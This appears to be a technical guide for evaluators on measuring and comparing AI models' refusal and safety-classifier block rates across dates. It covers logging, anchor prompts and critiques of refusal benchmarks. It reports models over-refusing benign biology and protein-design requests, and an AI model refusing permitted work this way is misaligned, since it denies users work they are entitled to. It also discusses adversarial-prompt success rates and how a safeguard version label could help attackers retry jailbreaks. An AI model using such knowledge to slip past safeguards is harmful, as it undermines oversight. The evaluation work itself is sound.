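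The accompanying text is a poor substitute for these fields, and Anthropic warns that its wording is not stable. For a blocked cybersecurity request on Fable 5, Anthropic's example explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." AWS's example on Bedrock for the same model and category is worded differently and mentions Anthropic's usage policy. A script that searches for "declined" would miss the AWS version.

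Some providers have offered a *backend fingerprint*, a short code that changes when the system behind a model changes. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes a code in every response that changes with the model's parameters, the server settings or the infrastructure. OpenAI defined its version more narrowly, as a code for the backend configuration the model runs with.

In practice the code has been hard to use. *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports a developer's tests of several older OpenAI models, with four trials for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned one code three times and another once, presumably because OpenAI was running more than one configuration at the time. An evaluator who tested once a week could have mistaken that variation for an update. Schmalbach, a software developer, adds that the field is optional, can be empty, and doesn't show which component changed. These definitions also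 don't guarantee that the code covers safety classifiers, which may run on separate servers.

The account's standing is even harder to observe. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. New risky activity can extend the checks. An evaluator should therefore record what the account sent in the weeks before the test as well as during it.

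An organisation can also lose its access because of a test. On the specialist cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if it hasn't attached a separate identifier to each user, but may suspend only the user concerned if it has. A laboratory that runs its tests and its ordinary work under one account without identifiers therefore risks losing access for both. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, and that its enforcement criteria may change with usage or new models.

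### How Inspect logs a refusal

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s open-source evaluation software, translates many of these signals into common terms. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records a block by one of Anthropic's classifiers under the stop reason "content_filter", with the policy category and the explanation. If several categories triggered the block, it can list them all.

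By default, Inspect then scores the blocked response like any other output. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI warns looks the same as a genuine failure at the task. Suppose a model attempts 100 cybersecurity tasks, and a classifier blocks 35 of them. The model solves 40 of the other 65, so it scores 40%. If the provider loosens the classifier to block only five tasks, and the model solves the same share of unblocked tasks, its score rises to about 58%. This would look like a large gain in skill, even though the model had not changed.

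Since 16 September 2026, Inspect has had an option, "fail_on_refusal", that marks a refused task as an error and names the model and category. Evaluators who turn it on also need to tell Inspect to continue after errors, or the first refusal ends the whole run.

Retries also affect the count. One of Inspect's standard agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all. If a classifier has a 30% chance of blocking each attempt, and attempts are independent, the agent without retries is left with a refusal 30% of the time. The agent with three retries is left with one only if all four attempts are blocked, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Two teams could report these different rates for the same prompt on the same day, so the number of retries belongs in the record.

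When fallback is on, Inspect logs the model the evaluator requested, the model that answered and the chain of handoffs between them. It also counts fallback answers for each task. This count can be much higher than the number of blocks because it includes turns that sticky routing sent straight to the second model. The chain of handoffs is empty for those turns.

### Where test software lags behind

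UK AISI's page differs from Anthropic's on two points. The first is whether a fallback response shows why the original model's classifier blocked the request. UK AISI writes that the API does not report the category in this case, but in November Anthropic's documentation showed it inside the handoff marker.

Both may have been right when written. In June, Anthropic documented a marker that named the two models and gave no category. UK AISI seems to have updated only parts of its page, which also gives two billing rules. One passage says the declined attempt is unbilled, which was the rule in June, and another says Anthropic bills it for some categories, which is the later rule. Alternatively, Inspect may still request the older response format, in which case its users might not receive the category. An evaluator can check by looking for the marker in a raw response.

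The second disagreement is about which models can take over from Fable 5. UK AISI lists only Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic also permits Opus 5. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, so UK AISI's sentence was probably written in the summer and not updated. An evaluator can check this through the API, where Anthropic publishes the permitted list for each model. Customers on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry can't retrieve the list that way.

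These small errors in good documentation can affect results. An evaluator who trusts the page may never collect the categories, and then can't tell whether a rise in fallbacks came from biology or cybersecurity.

The software changes quickly too. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists versions 0.3.263 to 0.3.287 between 3 September and 31 October, or 25 version numbers in about eight weeks. Several changed how Inspect treats refusals:

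| Date | Change in Inspect |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Certain safety refusals from Grok become content-filter stops instead of failed samples |
| 1 October | OpenAI's biological-risk blocks become content-filter stops instead of failed samples |
| 6 October | Logs keep the provider's request IDs, including those of retried requests |
| 14 October | Logs keep the response headers of each model call |

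Suppose OpenAI blocked 20 of 100 biology prompts in both September and October. An evaluator who discarded failed samples and counted content-filter stops would report no blocks out of 80 in September and 20 out of 100 in October. An upgrade to the test software would have caused the whole increase, with no change in OpenAI's safeguards. Evaluators can avoid this by using one version of Inspect for an entire series, or by rescoring the old logs under the new rules if the logs contain enough detail.

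### A record for one test run

The record below is for a hypothetical biology test of Fable 5. The evaluator needs to record fields such as the serving model and the stop reason for every response, and the other fields once for the whole run.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to explain later |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end, in UTC | 24 November 2026, 09:00–11:40 | Whether the run came before or after a revision |
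| Surface | Anthropic API, streaming off | Differences between products |
| Account | Ordinary, unverified; 1,200 biology requests in the past week | Relaxed rules or additional checks |
| Region | Requests sent from Ireland | Rules that differ by country |
| Requested model | claude-fable-5 | Change of weights |
| Fallback setting | claude-opus-4-8, by name | Change of routing |
| Serving model | claude-opus-4-8 | Who wrote the answer |
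| Stop reason and category | "end_turn"; handoff category "bio" | Which layer acted, and on what subject |
| Request hash and settings | SHA-256 code; output limit 1,024 tokens | Edits to prompts, tools or settings |
| Request ID and headers | As returned; fallback header dated 2026-07-01 | Change of API format |
| Guardrail version | None | Filters that the customer added |
| Test software | Inspect 0.3.287, no retries | Change of scoring |
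| Anchor result | 198 of 400 blocked before; 204 of 400 after | Change during or between runs |
| Archived documentation | Refusal page, model page and changelog, saved that morning | Change in the meaning of any field |

The evaluator should record the UTC time of each response, because a revision can take effect partway through a long run. Even the announced day of a change can be uncertain, as it was for the August biology update.

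A hash of the request changes if any character changes, so an evaluator can use it to show that two runs used identical prompts without publishing them. The hash should cover everything the evaluator sends, including the names and descriptions of tools. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a user whose conversation supposedly switched models before he had typed anything, because a connected data source had "Global_Burden_of_Disease" in its name. The story is unverified, but Anthropic warns that wording in a tool description can trigger the classifier that protects the model's reasoning.

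The dated header, which selects a version of Anthropic's fallback feature, is easy to overlook, but the same request can behave differently under another date. For example, when a request for Sonnet 5.5 uses a particular reasoning setting, the July version adjusts that setting so that Sonnet 5 can take over. The June version rejects the request unless the developer makes the adjustment.

The request ID is useful mainly to the provider. If an evaluator disputes a result and supplies the ID, the provider may be able to look up which classifier version handled the request. Evaluators should save any safety alerts for the same reason. Each OpenAI alert includes the request ID, the model, a general error type and a field showing whether OpenAI registered a block on the request. OpenAI cautions that this field doesn't confirm that the response stopped.

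### One page in June and in November

Providers usually edit their documentation in place, so the earlier text disappears unless somebody has saved it. Two copies of Anthropic's page on refusals and fallback, from 16 June and 24 November 2026, differ considerably.

| Subject | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 | Six, including Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Named block categories | Four | Five, with "general_harms" added |
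| Category in the handoff marker | No | Yes |
| Block before any output | Free, and outside the rate limits | Billed in three categories; always counts towards the limits |
| Block after the API has already run a tool, such as web search | A refusal, even with fallback on | No statement |
| Where fallback works within one call | Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS | Claude API and Claude on Google Cloud, in the version that Anthropic manages |

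The new category, "general_harms", covers parts of the usage policy outside the other four. In June, a block in one of those areas would presumably have had no category. If a test produced 50 uncategorised blocks in June, then 10 uncategorised blocks and 40 marked "general_harms" in November, the classifiers may have behaved identically on both dates. An evaluator without the June page might report that Anthropic had introduced 40 new blocks. Even with the archived page, an evaluator couldn't rule out a new classifier, because Anthropic might have added one along with the label.

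The change to the rate limits can affect test results. In June, an evaluator could send thousands of prompts without using up the account's allowance if the classifiers blocked them immediately. By November, the same test could hit the limit partway through and return errors instead of the remaining results.

In June, Anthropic noted on the page that if Fable 5 searched the web through its API and a classifier then fired, the user got a refusal. Anthropic had removed that note by November, and the page doesn't establish whether the behaviour also changed. An evaluator testing agents would have to check this.

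With two copies saved 161 days apart, an evaluator can tell only that a change happened sometime between them. Weekly copies would narrow that to seven days at almost no cost, so an evaluator who can't afford weekly tests can still save the pages every week.

### Anchor prompts

Documentation covers only the changes a provider chooses to announce. To detect other changes to the stack, an evaluator can run *anchor prompts*, a fixed set of prompts repeated at intervals.

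A good set of test prompts includes clearly harmless ones that should always get an answer and clearly harmful ones that should always fail. The harmless prompts will reveal a filter that is broken or has become much stricter. The harmful prompts will reveal a missing filter only if the evaluator records which layer stopped each request, because the model's own refusals can mask the filter's absence. The set should cover every policy category the provider names, because the provider may revise one without changing the others.

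Most of the sensitivity comes from borderline prompts. Suppose a classifier's chance of blocking a prompt is p, and a slight change of threshold moves each prompt's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same small amount d. The chance of a block then changes by about d × p(1 − p). Over n runs, chance variation in the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

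d × √(n × p(1 − p)).

Detecting a shift in the classifier takes the fewest runs with a prompt that it blocks half the time. A prompt that it blocks 5% of the time needs about five times as many runs to reveal the same shift, and one that it blocks 1% of the time needs about 25 times as many. An evaluator can find borderline prompts by running a few hundred candidates ten or twenty times each and keeping those with mixed results. The evaluator should then use fresh runs to set the baseline, because some of the selected prompts will have looked borderline by luck.

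The evaluator also has to decide in advance how large a change in the block rate will trigger an alarm. For example, an evaluator might run 40 borderline prompts ten times each per day, with an average block rate of 50%. If the 400 runs are independent, the daily rate has a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard deviations from a well-measured baseline, or 7.5 points, would give about one false alarm a year. An alarm set at two, or 5 points, would give about 17.

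With the stricter threshold, a real shift of ten points would set off the alarm on the first day about 84% of the time. A shift of five points would set it off on only about 16% of days, so the evaluator would typically wait most of a week to notice it. Averaging over several days would detect small, lasting shifts sooner but make short ones harder to detect.

The independence assumption is optimistic because results from the same day can vary together, for example with server load. The evaluator should measure the actual variation over the first few weeks and use it to set the threshold. Like other repeated trials, anchors should run with fallback off.

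An evaluator can run the anchors immediately before and after a larger test. In the record above, the classifier blocked 198 runs before and 204 after, a difference well within chance. If the second figure had been 260, the evaluator would know that something had changed during the test. The provider might have introduced a new classifier, or the test itself might have triggered additional checks. Rerunning the anchors from a second account with little recent activity would help to distinguish between these causes, if the provider's rules allow it.

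### Low-cost tests for a changed model

Other tests look for changes in the weights or in the software that runs them, and they can be extremely cheap. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes two that he developed with colleagues. Both send very short prompts and ask for a single token of output.

The first uses *log probabilities*, numbers some APIs return that show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These vary slightly between identical requests because of how the hardware does calculations, but their averages are stable enough to reveal small changes in the model. Chauvin puts the cost of hourly checks on GPT-4.1 at $0.14 a year.

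The second works without log probabilities. It tries thousands of short inputs and keeps the *border inputs*, for which the model's first token varies even at a very low temperature. For these inputs, the top two tokens are nearly tied, so almost any change to the model will favour one of them. In the standard formula, the odds between two tokens depend on the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. If an update moves that difference by 0.02, a token's chance rises from 50% to about 88% at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1.

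Chauvin and his colleagues ran both methods on commercial APIs and found multiple undisclosed changes. They also found one that a provider had announced but customers could easily have missed. In January, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model about twice the size.

Neither method transfers easily to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't provide log probabilities or allow a custom temperature for it. An evaluator could still look for inputs whose first output token varies at the default temperature. But if that temperature is close to 1, detecting a shift in a token's probability from 50% to 50.5% at three standard deviations would take about 180,000 samples on each date. Larger shifts would take fewer samples.

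Like the proxies that measure only the model, both methods fail to detect classifiers, because a short, harmless input contains nothing for a classifier to block.

Running model tests alongside anchor prompts makes both more informative. If responses to the anchor prompts change but the model test results don't, the likely cause is a change to a classifier, an account rule or the provider's system prompt. If only the model test results change, the provider has probably changed the weights or serving software in a way that hasn't yet affected the anchor responses. If both change at once, the model is a plausible cause of the change in refusals, but the provider may also have revised a classifier that day.

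### A version label for safeguards

Providers could remove much of this guesswork by returning a label, such as "sg-7f3a", that changes whenever they change a safeguard but doesn't describe the classifier or its threshold. An evaluator who saw the same label in September and November could rule out a classifier revision and concentrate on the prompts, the account and the model. Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change to their models and infrastructure, and this label would extend that disclosure to the filters.

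The label could also help attackers. Someone with a collection of failed jailbreaks could wait for a new label and try them all again before the provider fixed any weaknesses in the new classifier. An attacker whose method stopped working could check the label to learn whether the provider had fixed the weakness or only flagged the account. Separate labels for each classifier would also show attackers which one to probe.

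Attackers can already get some of this information by running their own anchor prompts, and many revisions are public. Anthropic, for example, announced its July and August classifiers. The label would therefore help a patient attacker less than an evaluator with a small budget. It would still make the attacker's work easier and more precise, and a provider that has seen serious attacks has reason to care about that.

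Delaying disclosure would remove most of the risk. The provider could return a random code with each response and publish, 30 days later, which codes belonged to the same safeguard version. Attackers would lose the advantage of knowing about a change on the day it happened. The delay would matter little to evaluators who compare results from different months, and those who need the information sooner could get it under a confidentiality agreement.

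Experience with fingerprints suggests two further conditions. The label should cover only the safeguards, since a code that also changes with every server adjustment soon stops being useful. It should also identify experiments, so that an evaluator whose requests reach two classifier versions on one day sees two labels and can analyse the results separately. Inspect now saves response headers, so if providers put the label there, evaluators could start collecting it without new software.

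### What reporting standards ask for

Existing standards cover parts of this record. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, and to monitor how a system and its components behave in production. An evaluator could do this by using anchor prompts and keeping a record like the one above, but the framework is too general to specify either.

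The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about safeguards. Its safety and security chapter asks providers of the most capable models to describe their mitigations in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to update the report if something materially undermines their grounds for considering the risks acceptable. A serious weakness in a classifier could meet that test. A revision that mainly reduces false positives, like Anthropic's in August, probably would not, although it would make outside measurements of the block rate obsolete. Outside evaluators also may not see the details, because the reports go to the regulator.

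STREAM (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, comes closest to what a reader of a refusal test needs. It asks developers to state which model version they tested and which safeguards were active. For a refusal test, they would also need to give the date and, if providers begin to issue them, a safeguard label. Fable 5 blocked very different sets of biology questions on 6 August and 8 August, yet "production classifiers on" described it equally well on both dates.

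## Comparing refusal results from different dates

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it changed both the weights and the cybersecurity safeguards. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September would have measured the combined effect of the two changes. To separate them, the evaluator would need results for other combinations, such as Fable 5 with the new safeguards, which Anthropic may never have offered.

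### Four combinations and two results

Suppose an evaluator measures the block rate on a fixed set of harmless prompts, and the provider replaces both the model and the safeguards between the two tests. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 5% |
| New model | Not measured | 9% |

A published comparison usually gives only the 12% and the 9%, a fall of three points. The 5% splits that fall into two steps. Putting the new safeguards on the old model lowers the block rate from 12% to 5%, and replacing the model behind those safeguards raises it from 5% to 9%:

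−3 = (5 − 12) + (9 − 5) = −7 + 4.

A customer choosing between the two products can ignore the split, because users experience only the overall three-point fall. But the change of model raised the block rate, so it would be wrong to conclude from the fall that the new model refuses less.

The separate effects of the model and the safeguards can also be easier to detect than their sum. With 1,000 prompts run once in each cell, the three-point fall is about 2.2 times its standard error, while the safeguards' effect is 5.7 times and the model's effect 3.5 times. With only 200 prompts, the fall would be about the size of its standard error, so an evaluator might report no change even though both the model and the safeguards had changed.

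The empty cell matters because the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes. If the cell were 13%, the new model would add only one percentage point with the old safeguards in place, compared with four with the new ones. This could happen if the old classifier already blocked most of the harmless prompts that the new model refuses. If every prompt had the same chance of being stopped at each layer, and the layers acted independently, the block-rate formula would give 15.7% for the empty cell, and the order would hardly matter. An evaluator with only three cells should therefore describe the four points as the effect of changing the model with the new safeguards in place.

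### Filling a missing cell

The easiest method is to rerun the old model on the day of the new model's test, with the same prompts, account and test software. This shows how the old model performs with the new safeguards only if those safeguards now apply to it. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model individually, so a rerun will often test the old model with its own safeguards. The evaluator then learns whether the earlier result still holds and how the two products differ on one date, but can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards.

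Biology on Fable 5 is an exception. Before Anthropic revised the biology classifier in August, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that the model refused 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4%) from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 later shared the revised classifier. Anyone who ran those questions on both models in September could have compared the old and new models under the new safeguards, and compared the old model's results with those the paper reported under the old safeguards.

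Evaluators can rerun a test on the old model only until the provider retires it, so the best time is just after a new release, when both models are usually available. Saved answers are a partial substitute. An evaluator can regrade them years later, but can't find out what a new production classifier would have done with them.

The second method is to test both models with the classifiers off. This measures the models' own refusals, from which an evaluator can sometimes calculate the missing cell. Suppose that, without classifiers, the old model refuses 2% of the harmless prompts and the new one 6.1%. The new product answers 91% of the prompts. Dividing by the new model's 93.9% gives the share that the classifiers let through, and multiplying by the old model's 98% gives the share that the old model would answer behind them:

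0.91 × 0.98 / 0.939 ≈ 0.95.

The missing block rate is then about 5%. This calculation assumes that the classifiers treat both models alike and that the prompts are similar enough to share one rate. If the prompts differ too much, the evaluator has to do the calculation separately for each one. Few outsiders can switch off a provider's classifiers, and once a model is retired, only the provider can run this test unless it has released the weights.

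In the third method, the provider keeps the old safeguards available for a joint test. It could then test all four combinations of model and safeguards without exposing the public to an outdated filter. The US government's CAISI compared old and new safeguards in July, which shows that a provider can give testers access to both versions, although Anthropic published no rates from that comparison.

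Safeguards built for one model also limit this method. If the developer refits a probe to the new model, the result is a new filter that applies the old policy, so the provider should specify what "old safeguards" means on the new model. The provider also has to keep the retired weights and old classifiers in working order.

### Three Claude models in one month

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three, and the prompts in each group describe the same kind of task for different proteins. The benign version names an ordinary human protein, the borderline version names a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. Each model received every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt.

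The panel included three successive versions of Claude Opus:

| Prompts | Refused by Opus 4.5 | Refused by Opus 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going by the majority of the five runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign and two were borderline. (The paper's discussion calls all 23 benign, which contradicts its own results.)

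Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in one sweep in May 2026, on days they don't specify, though they call the comparison longitudinal. The results therefore don't show what Opus 4.5 blocked when it was new. For comparing products, this method is better than using old published figures because the prompts and scoring were the same. But each version ran behind whatever safeguards Anthropic had given it that month, so the comparison from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 still has only two of the four cells.

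The model was accessed through an API, most likely Anthropic's own. The paper lists that API among its access routes, but different passages name Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, as the source of responses marked as filtered. The record should include the route for each model, because a cloud platform can add its own filters.

Weidener and colleagues did not separate classifier blocks from model refusals. They counted every filtered response as a direct refusal and gave it the reason "safety policy" without showing it to the AI judges. They then report that 99.8% of Claude's refusals have this reason, and infer that Claude relies on a few standard refusal templates. Much of that figure probably comes from their rule for coding filtered responses.

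Other results are better evidence that a filter did most of the blocking. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal from a Claude model came from a filter. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also gave the same result in 697 of 703 matched runs. A shared classifier would explain this agreement better than each model writing its own refusals, since the models have different weights and the test used a setting that makes answers vary.

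A follow-up test on 36 of the prompts varied the system prompt. When it said to refuse if in doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of benign prompts, the same share as with no system prompt. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7% of the whole set. Such an instruction should change the refusal rate if the model itself produces the refusals, but it may have no effect on a separate classifier.

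A stricter classifier on Opus 4.7 is therefore the most likely cause of the 23 new refusals, although the new weights may have contributed. Weidener and colleagues similarly attribute the gap between Anthropic and other providers to the access path, not to the weights alone. Yet they also suggest that training on human feedback may have made Opus 4.7 too conservative. Such training could explain refusals that the model wrote itself, but it doesn't explain blocks by a separate filter well. A count of filtered responses for each version would have helped to settle this.

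They also conclude that the change worsened calibration without improving safety, because benign refusals rose while dual-use refusals stayed the same. The harm to legitimate users is well supported, but the lack of any safety gain isn't, because all three versions refused every dual-use prompt and that rate could not rise. A stricter classifier might stop more disguised requests, which the study did not test.

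The 23 prompts are also not independent evidence. Eight are among the nine benign prompts that ask for a *binder*, a protein made to attach to a chosen target, and five are among the six that ask for a completely new protein. A single change in how the stack treats such requests could explain most of the increase. On another set of biology prompts, *BioTIER* (2026) reports 33 wrongly refused prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7. In RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Sonnet 4.6, so even the ranking of the two models depends on the prompts.

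The study supports the narrower claim that in May 2026, a researcher using Claude through an API would have had many more harmless protein-design requests refused with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6.

### Two generations of multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared tests from different periods on *multimodal* models, which accept images as well as text. The study used 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half with images. The first phase covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and the second covered a successor to each. Human raters scored every response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

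Ford and colleagues tested all the models through official APIs, in single exchanges. The paper gives neither test dates nor exact model identifiers, so nobody can match its results to a known revision. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see the providers' moderation layers, and they don't report classifier blocks separately. They tested the old models only in the first phase and the new ones only in the second. The study therefore has the same two cells as most published comparisons, but its old and new models don't share a test date.

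They report that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Their success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so even a mildly harmful answer counts as a success. Their published counts also make it possible to apply a higher threshold:

| Old and new model | Ratings of mildly harmful or worse | Ratings of moderately harmful or worse |
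|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2%, 26.6% | 15.2%, 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 10.7%, 19.1% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62.4%, 54.9% | 53.4%, 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 38.6%, 33.9% | 30.9%, 26.9% |

With the higher threshold, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. The reported decline in OpenAI's models comes entirely from answers rated mildly harmful, whose share rose from 4% to 14%. For the other three families, the direction of change is the same at both thresholds.

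The raters also changed. The first phase had 17 raters and the second had 12, and one of the paper's statistical models includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group was stricter, the newer models would look more harmful than they were. The analysis adjusts for differences between individual raters, but it can't distinguish a stricter group from a more harmful generation if no rater scored both.

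A uniformly stricter group of raters would have raised all four families' scores, but two fell. However, a group quicker to call borderline answers mildly harmful could have affected GPT's and Claude's scores more, since few of their answers were seriously harmful. Raters disagreed most often over which of the two lowest scores to give. Ford and colleagues could check this without access to the old models by asking the second group to rate a sample of saved first-phase answers, without saying which model wrote them.

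The fall in refusals is much clearer. Raters marked default refusals, where the model simply declined, in 63% of ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% for GPT-5. The second group of raters marked them in about 40% of ratings for Qwen Omni, so it was not just overlooking refusals. The fall fits OpenAI's move to safe completions, which could also explain why mild harm rose while serious harm fell. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have concluded that GPT-5 had almost no safeguards.

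Some of the paper's statements conflict with its data. It reports that Claude models had the highest default refusal rates in both phases, but by its counts, GPT-4o ranked first in one phase and Qwen Omni in the other. The main text gives GPT-4o success rates of 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. The appendix is probably right, because its overall rate of 19% matches the one in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), the original report on the first phase.

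The study supports the claim that successive products from these companies answered the same prompts differently, and that GPT-5 rarely gave the bare refusals common with GPT-4o. The term "alignment drift" suggests that what training had achieved changed, but two cells can't establish that.

### Which question each configuration answers

Capability benchmarks now face the same problem, and some state clearly how they handled blocked requests. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks that involve predicting how an environment, such as a database or a game, will respond to an action. They counted blocked tasks as failures and published the number of blocked tasks for each affected model, attributing nearly all the blocks to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards.

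| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked | 1,309 (80%) | 668 (41%) |
| Success rate, blocks counted as failures | 7.3% | 21.6% |
| Success rate on the remaining tasks | 36.8% | 36.6% |

The first success rate nearly tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while the second, calculated from the published counts, barely changed. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from fewer blocks rather than greater skill. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Fable 5 answered only 323 tasks and Fable 5.1 answered 964, and the additional tasks may have been easier or harder. Comparing the models on the tasks both answered would be fairer.

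These counts also provide an outside check on Anthropic's claim of about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives with Fable 5.1. Blocks in this test fell by 49%. The two figures measure different things, since Saban and colleagues did not use Anthropic's definition of a false positive and Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch. But both indicate a large drop in blocks.

The right configuration depends on what the reader wants to know:

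| Configuration | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on, blocks counted as failures | How much of this work can a customer do with this model alone? |
| Classifiers on, blocked items left out | How well does the model do on the items it was able to answer? |
| Classifiers on, with fallback | What does a customer get when a second model answers blocked requests? |
| Classifiers off | What could the model do for someone who got past the classifiers? |

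Artificial Analysis's "with fallback" scores measure what a customer receives, while Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off help judge the danger if the classifiers fail, so neither can replace the other in a comparison over time.

Okonkwo and colleagues published two of these scores for Fable 5. On MedQA it got 79.7% with refusals counted as failures and 96.6% with them left out. If one article quoted the first figure in July and another quoted the second in September, the model would appear to have improved by 17 points even though it had not changed. The higher figure also isn't directly comparable with the 95.0% that Opus 4.8 scored, because Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the questions, while Fable 5's figure excludes the ones it refused.

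A missing label can mislead even the testers. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that another model had answered in 1,945 refused responses, and they say this conflicts with Anthropic's description of fallback to Opus 4.8. The simplest explanation is that they had not turned fallback on, since the paper doesn't mention that setting.

### Wording a claim

In a sentence comparing refusal results, the subject should match what the evaluator tested. "Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.6" is a claim about two models, so it requires a test with the classifiers off, or at least a separate count of the refusals each model wrote. If the figure includes classifier blocks, the subject should be the product or the API.

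| Claim about | Minimum evidence | Example of suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A named snapshot, a stated system prompt, and no classifier blocks in the figure | "Without production classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful prompts." |
| A deployed system on a date | The date, surface, account type and fallback setting, with the layers that were running | "On 24 November 2026, the API blocked 20% of our harmless biology prompts on Fable 5, from an unverified account with fallback off." |
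| A trend | The same prompts and scoring on several dates, with repeated runs | "The block rate rose in each of six monthly tests. We did not separate the model's effect from the safeguards'." |

The second and third examples are hypothetical. Claims about deployed systems belong in the past tense, because "the API blocks 20%" is a claim about today, and an earlier test can't guarantee that it is still true. If the provider made the measurement, the sentence should name the provider, as the first example does.

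Two results are enough to say that one is higher than the other, but not that refusals are rising or falling. Comparing a test from the five days in September when Opus 5 behaved differently with one from the week before would have suggested the start of a trend that didn't exist. When successive releases are tested in the same month, as in RefusalBench, the results can be described as changes from one release to the next, but not as changes over time.

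Causal claims need the most evidence. To say that the block rate fell because the provider loosened its classifier, an evaluator needs either the result for the old model behind the new safeguards or a test in which the provider changed only the classifier. Without either, the evaluator can say that the fall coincided with the classifier change and list the other changes made at the same time.

A higher block rate on harmless prompts shows that a system is more cautious, but to call it safer, an evaluator has to show that fewer harmful answers reach users. GPT-5, which almost never gives a bare refusal, shows how far these two measures can diverge.
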